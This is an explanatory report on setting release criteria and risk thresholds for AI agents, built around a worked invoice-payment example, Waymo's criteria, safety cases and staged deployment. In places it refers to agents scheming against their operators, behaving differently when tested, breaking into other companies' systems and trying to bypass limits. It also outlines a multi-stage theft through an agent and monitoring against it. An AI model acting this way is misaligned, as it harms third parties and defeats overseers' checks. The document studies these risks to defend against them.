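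Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a wider set of trials, their method underestimated the danger about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a danger deserves attention, but a factor of ten is a large error when being wrong would have serious consequences.

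The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones, that the line stays straight beyond the data, and that ten points are enough to fit it. The misuse tests also assumed that attackers don't learn from their failures. The forecast is harder to make for agents. Most of the misuse experiments read the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, which is quick for a single reply. An adopter usually can't do that for a 40-step run and would have to repeat the run instead. Measuring a one-in-10,000 chance that way would take tens of thousands of runs for each email.

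### Testing a long attack in pieces

To steal money through an agent, a thief might have to get it to accept a new contact, change the bank record, skip the phone call and make the payment, in that order. The whole sequence may be too rare to appear in any test, so evaluators sometimes test each stage separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what it proves when every attempt at every stage fails.

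The thief's chance of success depends on how much progress the thief keeps after a failure. Suppose the theft has four stages, each attempt at a stage works 1% of the time, and the thief can make 100 such attempts in total. If every failure sends the thief back to the beginning, the theft needs four successes in a row, and the chance is about one in a million. If the thief keeps each completed stage, any four successes are enough, and the chance is about 2%.

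The same test record therefore supports very different claims, depending on whether failures erase the thief's progress. Suppose the company tries each stage ten times and the agent resists every time. If failures erase all progress, the company can be 97.5% confident that the chance of a complete theft is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts. If progress survives, the company can say the same for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no stage is easier in real use than it was when tested from the prepared state, whatever the thief has done before. The tests can't check that assumption.

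The company can partly control which case applies. If a failed phone check cancels the new bank details and removes the new contact, the thief has to start again.

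## Choosing when the risk has not been measured

A company that can't measure how often its agent does harm can still work out how much harm it could afford. The invoice agent saves $30,000 a month over 2,000 runs, or $15 a run. If p is the chance that a run ends in harm and L is what a harmful run costs, the agent breaks even when

p × L = $15

An ordinary harmful run costs $2,000, so the agent pays for itself if fewer than 0.75% of its runs cause that loss. The worst harmful run costs $5 million, so the break-even rate for such runs is 3 in a million.

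By the rule of three, the pilot's 500 clean runs put the failure rate below 0.6%. That bound is low enough if duplicate payments and similar mistakes are the only danger. For the $5 million loss, the bound would have to be 2,000 times lower, which would take about a million clean runs, or nearly 42 years at 2,000 runs a month.

The same $15 also has to cover both kinds of harm. If the agent has 8 ordinary failures a month, they use up $16,000 of the savings, and the break-even rate for the $5 million loss falls to 1.4 in a million.

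Small changes in L can reverse the decision. If an ordinary harmful run costs $2,600 rather than $2,000 once the company counts staff time, the break-even rate drops to 0.58%, and the same pilot no longer supports release. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to agents, warns that an organisation could pick a loss figure or a margin that favours approval. It recommends declaring the figures and the decision rule before anyone reads the results. The head of accounts, who gets the credit for the savings, should not be able to revise the $2,000 figure after the pilot.

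### Expected value, ceilings and worst cases

The break-even calculation chooses by expected value: it multiplies each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total. This works well for small, frequent losses, which average out, but badly for losses the company can't survive. Suppose one agent makes 12 duplicate payments a month, costing $24,000, and another makes none but has a 0.48% chance each month of losing $5 million. The expected loss is the same, but a company with $3 million in the bank could absorb the first agent's losses and might not survive the second's. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about agents that can act, hand a decision to a person, or stop: policies with similar expected value can carry very different risks of extreme loss. An agent at the break-even rate of 3 in a million would have about a 7% chance each year of losing the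 $5 million, and about a 50% chance over ten years.

The company can deal with this problem by setting a fixed ceiling on risk that it won't exceed, however large the savings. If the directors accept at most a 1% chance a year of losing $5 million, the agent may cause that loss in no more than one run in 2.4 million, which is about seven times stricter than breaking even. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established refinement that adds a middle band between intolerable and acceptable risk. An organisation in that band must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under that rule, the company should keep the one-day hold on payments to new accounts even if it believes the agent is below the ceiling, because the hold costs little. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, to allow for tests that underestimate a model and safeguards that fail.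 Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out.

A risk ceiling is of little use if nobody can tell whether the risk is below it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may take, for example at 1% a month, which adds up to about 11% over a year. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator could promise such a cap and also promise that development would fall no more than a year behind, so that a rival could not take the lead. In Gan's scenario, the final model's danger without added protection is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all of the company's computing power on safety, that takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. This estimate depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.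 If it is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the work takes at least 34 months, and the regulator has to break one of the promises.

A company can plan for the worst case without using probabilities by picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is of little use to the invoice company. The agent could lose $5 million, but a forged email can also fool a clerk, so refusing the agent may have the same worst outcome. A more useful version assumes the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the evidence. After 500 clean runs that rate is 0.6%, and if each failure cost $5 million, the expected loss would be $60 million a month. The true figure is almost certainly far lower, but the company can't establish that from the pilot.

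Economists have used worst-case reasoning to design rules for firms that know more about a technology than their regulator does. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) derives a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experiments. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that nobody can scale back, controlled by a firm more willing to gamble than society is. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee. The regulator caps how far the firm may expand in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that privately learns of a danger can still go slower, which never leaves society worse off than the guarantee. The company's directors could set a similar limit for the accounts department by capping the agent's monthly runs, without having to know everything the department knows.

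A precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. The strictest version would require the million clean runs before release. If the company ran them as tests at the pace of real work, it would give up $15 million in savings, three times the loss it was trying to avoid. The rule therefore has to specify what evidence would be enough, and someone has to check that the company could get it in a reasonable time.

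### Limiting the loss when the rate is unknown

The company has much more control over L than over p. After n clean runs, the bound on p is 3/n, so the agent at least breaks even if no run can lose more than

L = $15 × n / 3 = $5 × n

A pilot of 500 clean runs therefore justifies a maximum loss of $2,500 a run. The company should arrange the agent's payments so that no single run can lose more than that, instead of trying to prove that a $5 million loss is rare. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly advises that an organisation might accept a higher failure rate with fewer controls where the harm is minor, but that it needs both controls that make failures rarer and controls that limit the damage where the stakes are high.

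The company needs to limit the total the agent can lose before somebody notices a fault, as well as the loss on each run. One shared fault could spoil all 2,000 of a month's runs, and 2,000 losses of $2,500 come to $5 million. If clerks would spot the fault within a day, or about 100 runs, the most it could cost is $250,000.

For some harms, no such limit is possible. An agent that can read the customer database might publish all of it in one run, and nobody can retrieve the copies. A limit on payments does not stop an agent from breaking into another company's systems, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents did, or from injuring someone with equipment it controls. Slow harms are difficult too, because the total keeps growing until someone notices. In these cases the company can remove the access that makes the harm possible, have a person make the dangerous decisions, or not use the agent. It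 could also look for stronger evidence, but Ziosi and colleagues note that data on rare, severe harms are sparse. Assessors then have to rely on expert judgement, and researchers know little about how well that works for advanced AI.

### When waiting is worth what it costs

An organisation that can neither measure a risk nor limit the loss might wait until it knows more. Two papers explain when this makes sense. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop natural land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied whether to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

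*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) lists three conditions for this result: the future benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and the decision-maker may learn more later. The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits proportional to the investment, but the paper argues that the result also holds widely outside those cases. The value of keeping the choice open until the information arrives is called *quasi-option value*, or option value.

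Suppose the invoice agent's savings depend on dismissing the accounts clerks, whose knowledge of the suppliers the company could not easily replace. The directors think there is an 80% chance that the agent is sound and will save $30,000 a month for two years, or $720,000. If it isn't sound, dismissing the clerks will cost the company $1 million overall. Acting now has an expected value of 0.8 × $720,000 − 0.2 × $1 million = $376,000, so the directors would go ahead if they relied on an ordinary calculation.

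Now suppose an outside investigation will settle the question in three months. If the company waits, it has an 80% chance of 21 months' savings and no chance of the $1 million loss, so the expected value is 0.8 × $630,000 = $504,000. Waiting gives up $72,000 in expected savings but avoids an expected loss of $200,000, so it is worth $128,000 more than acting now. If the investigation would take more than about eight months, the company would do better to act now. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the general rule that one should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

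An irreversible choice can still be worth making after accounting for option value. Arrow and Fisher, quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), write that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, waiting gains nothing if nothing can be learned. A company that postpones its agent "until the technology matures" should therefore be able to name what it expects to find out, from whom, and by when.

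Sometimes people can get the information they need only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to learn how much oil there is. The need for information then strengthens the argument for some development. They thought this was uncommon in environmental decisions, because scientists can usually study a forest without cutting it down. They also pointed out that a little development might provide most of the information. Economists now disagree over similar questions about AI.

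### The dispute over how fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. A planner who is neutral about risk learns from the passage of time alone, becoming more confident with each year that no disaster occurs. The planner should adopt the technology in a sector when

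gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss if disaster strikes

where μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes both the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced.

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption should speed up later. When the possible damage is large, a faster-improving technology eventually calls for slower adoption, because the damage grows faster too. When the possible damage is small, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

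In their numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, half of the sectors can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. Their formula also implies that the first sectors adopt the 3.8% technology after about 9 years and the 2.6% technology after about 18, so adoption of the faster technology starts sooner but takes much longer to reach the riskiest sectors. These long delays depend heavily on the assumptions, including that the new technology starts out no better than the old, so waiting gives up almost no output at first. The case for deploying early is stronger for an agent that saves money from its first day.

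Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In this model there are two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. With no adoption, nobody learns anything. If b is the benefit of full adoption per period, d is the damage if the technology is harmful (with d greater than b), and δ is the weight on the second period, then full and immediate adoption is best when adoption is reversible and the probability of harm is at most

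(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Without learning, the limit would be lower, at b/d. A planner may therefore adopt a technology that looks like a bad bet, because one period of use will show whether to keep it.

The table works through an example in which the damage is four times the benefit and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. (The 2024 manuscript has slips in two of its final formulas, including the one above, so these figures come from its underlying equations.)

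| Probability that the technology is harmful | Share adopted with no learning | With learning, if reversible | With learning, if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 27% | None | All | 45% |
| 35% | None | All | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimist more careful and can persuade a moderate pessimist to start on a limited scale. Gans also finds that when adoption is reversible and all the learning can happen in a laboratory, learning has no effect on the speed of adoption. In that case, a planner who expects the technology to do more good than harm should adopt it at once.

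The two models disagree mainly about where information comes from. That is a question of fact, and the answer differs from one harm to another. What Anthropic and OpenAI learned from internal use supports Gans on failures that appear only in long, varied work. But a little use is enough to reveal a common failure. If the invoice agent makes duplicate payments in 1% of runs, a 500-run pilot is 99% likely to show at least one.

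The chance of seeing a rare failure rises roughly in proportion to use, as Gans assumes, but the company can learn about the $5 million loss this way only by suffering it. It can learn much more cheaply from near misses, planted forgeries and other companies' incidents, without widening the agent's use.

Gans adds that in this model of learning by use, reducing the damage also reduces the benefit of adopting quickly to learn, at least when adoption is reversible. For the invoice company, a firm limit on losses therefore makes it less urgent to discover every way the agent can fail.

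### The cost of delay, and who bears the risk

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Each month without the agent costs the invoice company $30,000, and a public body that delays a useful agent may leave people waiting longer for a benefit or a permit. Gans cites studies in which AI raised productivity, especially among less skilled and less experienced workers. Companies also learn little if they all wait for another to go first. Caution can spread further than anyone intended, and Gans cites a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after a possible extension of product liability law.

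Delay is more damaging when there are rivals. A competitor with a working agent can cut its prices, and a laboratory that pauses may lose its lead to a less careful one. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading developer stopped improving its models, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. This is a serious argument against an open-ended pause, but it doesn't rule out a limited one. In one plan in Gan's model, a laboratory first works only on safety, then follows its original development schedule. The laboratory's computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late, it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

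In one version of the plan, the laboratory gives up 13% of the value of its services over five years, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The plan works only if computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it wouldn't suit a company whose resources stay the same. An adopter is usually in an easier position than a laboratory, because it can buy a better agent later and learn from earlier adopters' mistakes.

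Competition also pushes companies to adopt a technology too early when other people bear part of the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this happens because firms count only their own losses. They may even adopt in the wrong order if the uses that would most damage society do little damage to the firms themselves. A tax equal to the expected harm each firm ignores would correct this, but the government would have to know that amount for each sector. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk of disaster is low enough, and let firms in other sectors choose for themselves. In the model, some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage.

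Suppose that only $1 million of the $5 million loss would fall on the invoice company and the rest on its suppliers. Counting only its own losses, the company would break even at 15 catastrophic runs in a million instead of 3. If the true rate were 10 in a million, the company would save $15 a run and expect to lose $10, so it would go ahead, even though the company and its suppliers together would expect to lose $50 a run.

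Counting the suppliers' losses would correct the calculation, but the suppliers still would not have agreed to the risk. In an expected-value calculation, a large gain for one party can outweigh a loss for another, and the companies that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents broke into had no share in the gain and no chance to refuse. The invoice company can at least ask its suppliers for consent. It could tell them about the agent, let them insist on a phone call before any change to their bank details, and promise to cover their losses. If it has the money to keep that promise, it bears the whole $5 million, and its break-even rate returns to 3 in a million.

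## What release criteria for agents should require

The invoice company has worked out how much harm it can accept and now has to turn that figure into release criteria that someone can check before release. A criterion such as "the agent performed reliably in the pilot" is inadequate because the head of accounts could call almost any pilot reliable. It also doesn't cover stolen payments, which are unlikely to occur in a short pilot.

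### What makes a criterion usable

A usable criterion starts by naming a harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of Britain's nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers usually set thresholds for capabilities instead, such as skill at breaking into computers. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to work out how strong they must be, because the threshold doesn't specify how likely the harm is.

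Some developers judge a new model's risk by comparing it with their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can then rise across the industry without anyone noticing. If a company accepts any version that is at most 10% more dangerous than the last, ten updates could raise the risk to 2.6 times the original, even though every version passed.

The company should measure each harm at the level where it occurs. For example, an agent can get round a payment limit by splitting one payment into several, so the criterion has to cover everything the agent pays a supplier in a day.

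Each criterion also needs a threshold, with a margin for error. The invoice agent breaks even if 0.75% of its runs end in an ordinary mistake. If clerks notice half of these mistakes, the company needs 800 clean runs to show that the rate is no higher than 0.75%. But the company may have overestimated the share of mistakes that clerks notice, or the agent may change after the pilot. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.6% to allow for this, it needs 1,000 clean runs.

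Requiring a clean record can mean rejecting a good agent, though. An agent that does ordinary harm in 0.4% of runs would still save the company money, but would have only a 14% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a noticed failure. The company could instead require 4,000 runs and allow up to six noticed failures. An agent at the 0.6% threshold would still fail this test about 95% of the time, while the 0.4% agent's chance of passing would rise to 31%. The longer test would take another six weeks.

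The company has to choose the test and define what counts as a failure before the pilot begins. Otherwise, someone who sees seven failures will be tempted to blame one of them on the supplier. The company also has to give the decision to deploy to someone who can refuse and who gets no credit for the savings.

Nobody publishes thresholds the company could copy. El Filali and Bedar point out that regulators require evaluation without defining it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires some developers to use standardised tests that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't specify which tests or what score is good enough. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and practitioners rely on their own judgement. In the open-source agent projects the paper cites, only 7% to 8% of tests cover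 matters such as security, performance and recovery from faults.

### Matching the criteria to the agent's freedom

Researchers, AI developers and government institutes took part in an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. The resulting guidance on agents includes a principle called *validated deployment*. An organisation following it sets stricter criteria for agents that act more independently, work in more sensitive fields, or have a wider range of abilities. The criteria cover releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent.

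Under this principle, the invoice company would need less evidence for an agent that drafts payments than for one that makes them. If the agent handled hospital bills, the company would add criteria for medical privacy. The company could also set a withdrawal criterion, such as cutting off the agent's access to the payment page after a single payment to an unverified account.

Under this principle, developers build test environments and grading methods, outside evaluators check the agent independently, and the adopter decides how much freedom the agent gets and when to expand or restrict it. The invoice company can therefore use its vendor's tests, but it has to set its own pass mark. The guidance gives no numbers for this, and it says that testing and deployment have fewer established practices than other stages of an agent's life.

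Huo and colleagues give a more concrete readiness checklist. Before deployment, an organisation should record the agent's trajectories, study the failures common in its field, set acceptance criteria, test the whole workflow in a realistic copy of its systems, and arrange human oversight and rollback. After deployment, it should monitor trajectories, match users' complaints to the recorded trajectories, help failing runs recover, and use what it learns to improve the agent. It should also report how thoroughly it has tested the agent, including how many known kinds of failure the tests cover.

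Huo and colleagues recommend basing acceptance criteria on trajectories or the distribution of outcomes, not the output of a single run. A trajectory criterion for the invoice agent could require a recorded phone call to the supplier before any payment to a new account. An outcome criterion could allow at most six noticed failures in 4,000 runs. The company needs both, because the trajectory criterion catches runs that skipped the call but happened to cause no harm, and the outcome criterion catches harm that nobody wrote a rule about.

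Two items on the checklist are risky for an agent that makes payments. Huo and colleagues suggest letting a failing agent reflect and try again before anyone steps in, but a retry could pay a bill twice. They also suggest adding lessons from past runs to the agent's prompt, memory or tools. This creates a version that the pilot never tested, and they list who should audit such changes as an open question.

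### How Waymo approves a release

Release criteria for driverless cars are more mature. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria used at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies them before releasing safety-relevant software updates, expanding into new areas or introducing new vehicles. Most of the criteria have a counterpart for the invoice agent.

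| Waymo's criteria | What Waymo examines | A counterpart for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation | Whether staff have analysed the hazards, dealt with weaknesses and tested each requirement | Known ways to lose money, including forged emails and stolen passwords |
| Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk | Performance against benchmarks based on human drivers | Errors compared with those of clerks on the same invoices |
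| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Bills left unpaid because the agent gave up |
| Rules of the road, vulnerable road users | Compliance with traffic law, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists | Compliance with payment rules, and errors affecting small suppliers |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | Routes to the $5 million loss, and how often staff discover another |
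| Conservative severity estimates, risk management | The worst plausible result of each bug, and whether staff resolve serious risks on time | Blocked attempts, judged as if they had succeeded |
| Field safety | Problems on the road, with the power to suspend the service | Daily checks, with the power to stop payments |

At Waymo, each method has an owner who reports on the results. A committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets, which the company sets or reconfirms before each round of evaluation.

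As conditions of approval, the board sets how quickly to introduce the new release, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how to divide those miles among cities. The mileage limit restricts the harm an undetected fault can do, as a cap on monthly runs would for the invoice agent.

No criterion automatically outranks the others, so the board has to weigh them together, although a single event has sometimes blocked a deployment. This approach may suit a company with specialist staff and years of driving data. A small accounts department is safer with fixed thresholds, because with the same discretion it could find a reason to excuse any failed criterion. Favarò and colleagues don't publish Waymo's targets, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict the criteria are.

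Waymo often introduces a new measure for information only and adds it to the formal review once staff trust it. An adopter could do the same with a new test for agents. Even in the self-driving industry, practitioners still find acceptance criteria unclear and have no generally effective solution, according to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies.

### Building a safety case

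A safety case organises the evidence about an agent into an argument for a single claim, because separate criteria don't show whether the agent is safe enough overall. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to write software with a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 model.

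The safety case begins with the claim that, over the next three months, the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, defined as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The definition covers harm over the whole lifetime of the products the agent helps make.

The argument divides this claim into smaller ones. Half of the permitted risk, or 1 in 20,000, goes to harm involving human malice. A quarter goes to the agent's mistakes and another quarter to scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions. To keep scheming within its share, RobotCorp relies mainly on code checks and on physical limits that the robot's software can't override.

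Each smaller claim then needs evidence. To test the code checks, for example, RobotCorp would spread a harmful function across two to five code changes and count how often the checks detect it.

Finally, the team lists what safety engineers call *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The team recorded 18, including the possibility that several checking tools would miss the same fault. It also admitted that it had no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure. A checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes another useful question, which is whether anyone has looked for evidence against the claim.

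The team considered reusing DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed to cause severe harm by scheming. But that argument covered use inside Google, under Google's own oversight. Barrett and colleagues wrote, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The invoice company would have the same problem with any safety case from its vendor.

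An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), found that DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm. The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. Nobody had hidden anything in 2012 when the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

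Ziosi and colleagues object more broadly that engineers designed safety cases for mature technology, and that the method loses value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so a persuasive one may create false confidence. Even the early proposal *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which urges developers to start writing safety cases, advises against relying on them until the methods are more robust.

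*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) attributes some of these weaknesses to how AI researchers and developers use safety cases. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case during design and revise it until the system is taken out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only part of the evidence. For AI, the safety case tends to come at the end, to justify release. This risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which the safety case is a formality because the decision has already been made.

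Regular revision keeps a safety case up to date, but it doesn't reveal unknown dangers. It also takes a lot of work. Four people, with expert support, worked on the RobotCorp trial over 12 weeks and still had most of the evidence to gather. The claim would remain valid for only about that long.

An adopter can make the job easier by limiting the agent to one task and one version. Under the RobotCorp safety case, after any change to the model, the software around it or its permissions, the agent can only propose code until it passes the tests again.

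### When no valid test exists

Some harms have no valid test. The invoice company can't run the million trials it would need to show that a $5 million loss is rare enough, and an agent that recognises its tests may behave differently at work. The criteria should specify in advance whether the company will respond to such cases by narrowing the task, limiting the damage, refusing to release the agent, or openly accepting the risk for a fixed time. Otherwise, people may treat an untested harm as if it didn't exist.

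Narrowing the task is usually the best place to start. Barrett and colleagues could not support a claim about general use of Gemini 2.5 at RobotCorp, so they limited it to a coding agent for product developers. They still lacked evidence that this agent was safe to deploy, so they changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should pay for more safeguards and testing.

The invoice company can have clerks handle all payments to new accounts. These make up 5% of runs, so the company would give up about $1,500 a month in savings, but it would keep the agent away from the most likely route to the $5 million loss. The company has to enforce this through the agent's permissions, because someone could break a policy unnoticed. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in RobotCorp's ban on using the agent in its own safety review, which is only a policy.

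A limit on damage can replace evidence about how often the agent fails, because the company can test the limit directly. Testers can try to exceed it with a single payment, several smaller ones, or payments to a supplier registered under two names. The agent must have no way to change the limit. Such a limit can't help with a leaked customer database.

The company should refuse to release an agent when a harm could be severe, nobody can limit it, and it would affect people who haven't agreed to the risk. But if the company refused over every gap in the evidence, it would never release an agent.

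The company can accept some of the remaining risk for a fixed time if it could survive the loss and compensate anyone else affected. It should describe the harm in writing, explain why no valid test exists, and set a limit on the loss. It should also record who accepted the risk, when the acceptance expires, and what evidence the company will gather in the meantime. Waymo has a similar procedure for risks that remain above "very low" after staff have tried to reduce them. Someone must review and approve each risk, and staff track it against a deadline.

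The company should renew its acceptance of a risk only if it has gathered the evidence it promised and still finds the risk tolerable. Otherwise, renewal can become routine and small risks can add up.

### Criteria for the invoice agent

These criteria apply to a first release in which the agent pays existing suppliers and can't change their bank details. Clerks handle new accounts, with the one-day hold still in place. Before release, the company runs a two-month pilot in which clerks approve every payment. Any harmful payment the agent proposes counts as a failure, even if a clerk stops it. A director from outside the accounts department can refuse the release if the agent fails any criterion.

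| Harm | Level of measurement | Required before release | If the company can't show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or duplicate payments | Trajectory | No more than six noticed failures in 4,000 runs, and clerks catch at least 32 of 50 planted errors | Clerks continue to approve every payment |
| Theft through a forged email | Whole system | Testers using the agent's account can't edit bank details or pay a new account | Refuse release |
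| A large loss in one run | Whole system | The payment software stops any run from paying out more than $2,500 | Refuse release |
| Payments split to avoid approval | Whole system | The software blocks any payment that takes a supplier's total for the day above $2,500, across all runs and duplicate names | Allow one payment per supplier a day |
| Rules lost during a long run | Trajectory | The agent breaks no payment rule in 300 test runs, each long enough for the software to summarise the record several times | Shorten the runs so that the software never needs to summarise |
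| The same fault in every copy | Many agents | Clerks check each day's payments before the next day's runs begin, which limits the loss to $250,000 | Reduce the number of runs a day |
| Harm that nobody has foreseen | Whole system | The director accepts the remaining risk in writing for three months | Refuse release |

The $2,500 limit is the largest loss at which the agent still breaks even, assuming that 0.6% of its runs fail. The planted errors test the assumption that clerks notice at least half of the failures. Clerks who caught only half of errors would have about a 3% chance of catching 32 or more of 50 planted errors.

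Permission to operate ends after three months. It ends sooner if the vendor changes the model, the company changes the agent's tools or permissions, or clerks miss more than half of the errors planted in a monthly check. It also ends if the agent tries to bypass a limit, even if the attempt fails. Clerks then go back to approving every payment until the agent meets the criteria again.

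## Deploying in stages

The release criteria for the invoice agent cover only the gate between a supervised pilot and a limited first release. An agent usually passes several gates before it does the full job. What the company can learn before each gate depends on how much real work the agent has done and how closely people have watched it.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the company can learn | What it can't learn yet |
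|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Works in a copy of the accounts system, with invented suppliers | Whether the agent fails in situations that testers thought to create | How well the copy matches real work |
| Shadow use | Proposes payments on real invoices while clerks do the actual job | How often the agent and the clerks disagree about real paperwork | What happens after the agent acts |
| Small pilot | Makes real payments after a clerk approves each action | How the bank, the suppliers and the software respond | How the agent behaves when nobody corrects it |
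| Wider use | Pays ordinary bills alone and passes exceptions to a clerk | Whether mistakes grow without a clerk, and whether the right cases reach one | How often rare or slow failures occur |
| Full use | Does the whole job while staff monitor it | Rare failures, and changes over time | Harms that nobody monitors |

Companies tend to skip shadow use because the clerks still do all the work, so it saves no money. But it is the only stage in which the agent handles real invoices without making payments. If a forged email arrives with new bank details, the agent may accept them while the clerk calls the supplier and rejects them. The company then discovers the weakness without losing money to the fraud. Shadow use can't show whether the agent would pay twice if the bank's confirmation went missing, because the agent sends no payments to the bank.

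Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, divide deployment into four stages: simple simulated scenarios, tests in a realistic sandbox, a constrained pilot with extra oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. This order lets an organisation find failures while it can still contain and reverse them. Each stage also checks the results of the one before it. If the pilot's results don't match the sandbox's, Reid and colleagues advise finding out why before going further.

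They also suggest multiplying the failure rate found in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less like the real work. If no simulated run fails, the measured rate is zero and multiplying it changes nothing, so the company should multiply the upper bound on the rate instead. For example, 3,000 simulated runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1%, and a factor of five raises the forecast for the pilot to at most 0.5%. The factor of five is a guess, but the pilot will show if it was too low.

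### Failures that supervision hides

A pilot often has more human oversight than the company plans to keep after full deployment. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra oversight can hide problems that emerge when it is reduced. They were discussing coordination between several agents, but the same thing can happen with a single agent.

Suppose the invoice agent matches an invoice to the wrong supplier 8 times a month, in 0.4% of its runs. During the pilot, a clerk notices each time and corrects the supplier register. Without that correction, each wrong match would cause the agent to mishandle five more of the supplier's invoices. When the clerks stop making these corrections, the 8 bad runs a month become 48, or 2.4%.

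Counting the bad payments that clerks stop doesn't solve this problem, because the clerk's corrections kept the agent from ever proposing the later ones.

A better check is to let payments to a tenth of the suppliers go out without approval in the first release and keep approving the rest. The company has to divide the work by supplier rather than by run, because otherwise a clerk's correction on a supervised run would also help unsupervised runs for the same supplier. Over two months, the unsupervised group will have 400 runs and should contain one or two wrong matches, which would grow into a visible cluster. There is a 20% chance that it contains none, so finding no cluster would be only mildly reassuring.

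### Setting a gate

If clerks notice half of all failures, the invoice agent needs 1,000 runs with no noticed failures, or about two weeks' work, to reach the 0.6% bound. The 4,000-run test in the release criteria supports the same bound even if a few runs fail.

The number of runs and the length of the pilot are separate requirements. A thousand runs take only ten working days, and ten clean days are consistent with a shared fault that occurs on up to 26% of days. The 4,000-run pilot takes about 40 working days, which lowers that figure to 7% if all of them are clean. It also includes two month-ends, when an accounts department handles its most unusual paperwork. The company then has to wait for the suppliers' next statements before it finalizes the count.

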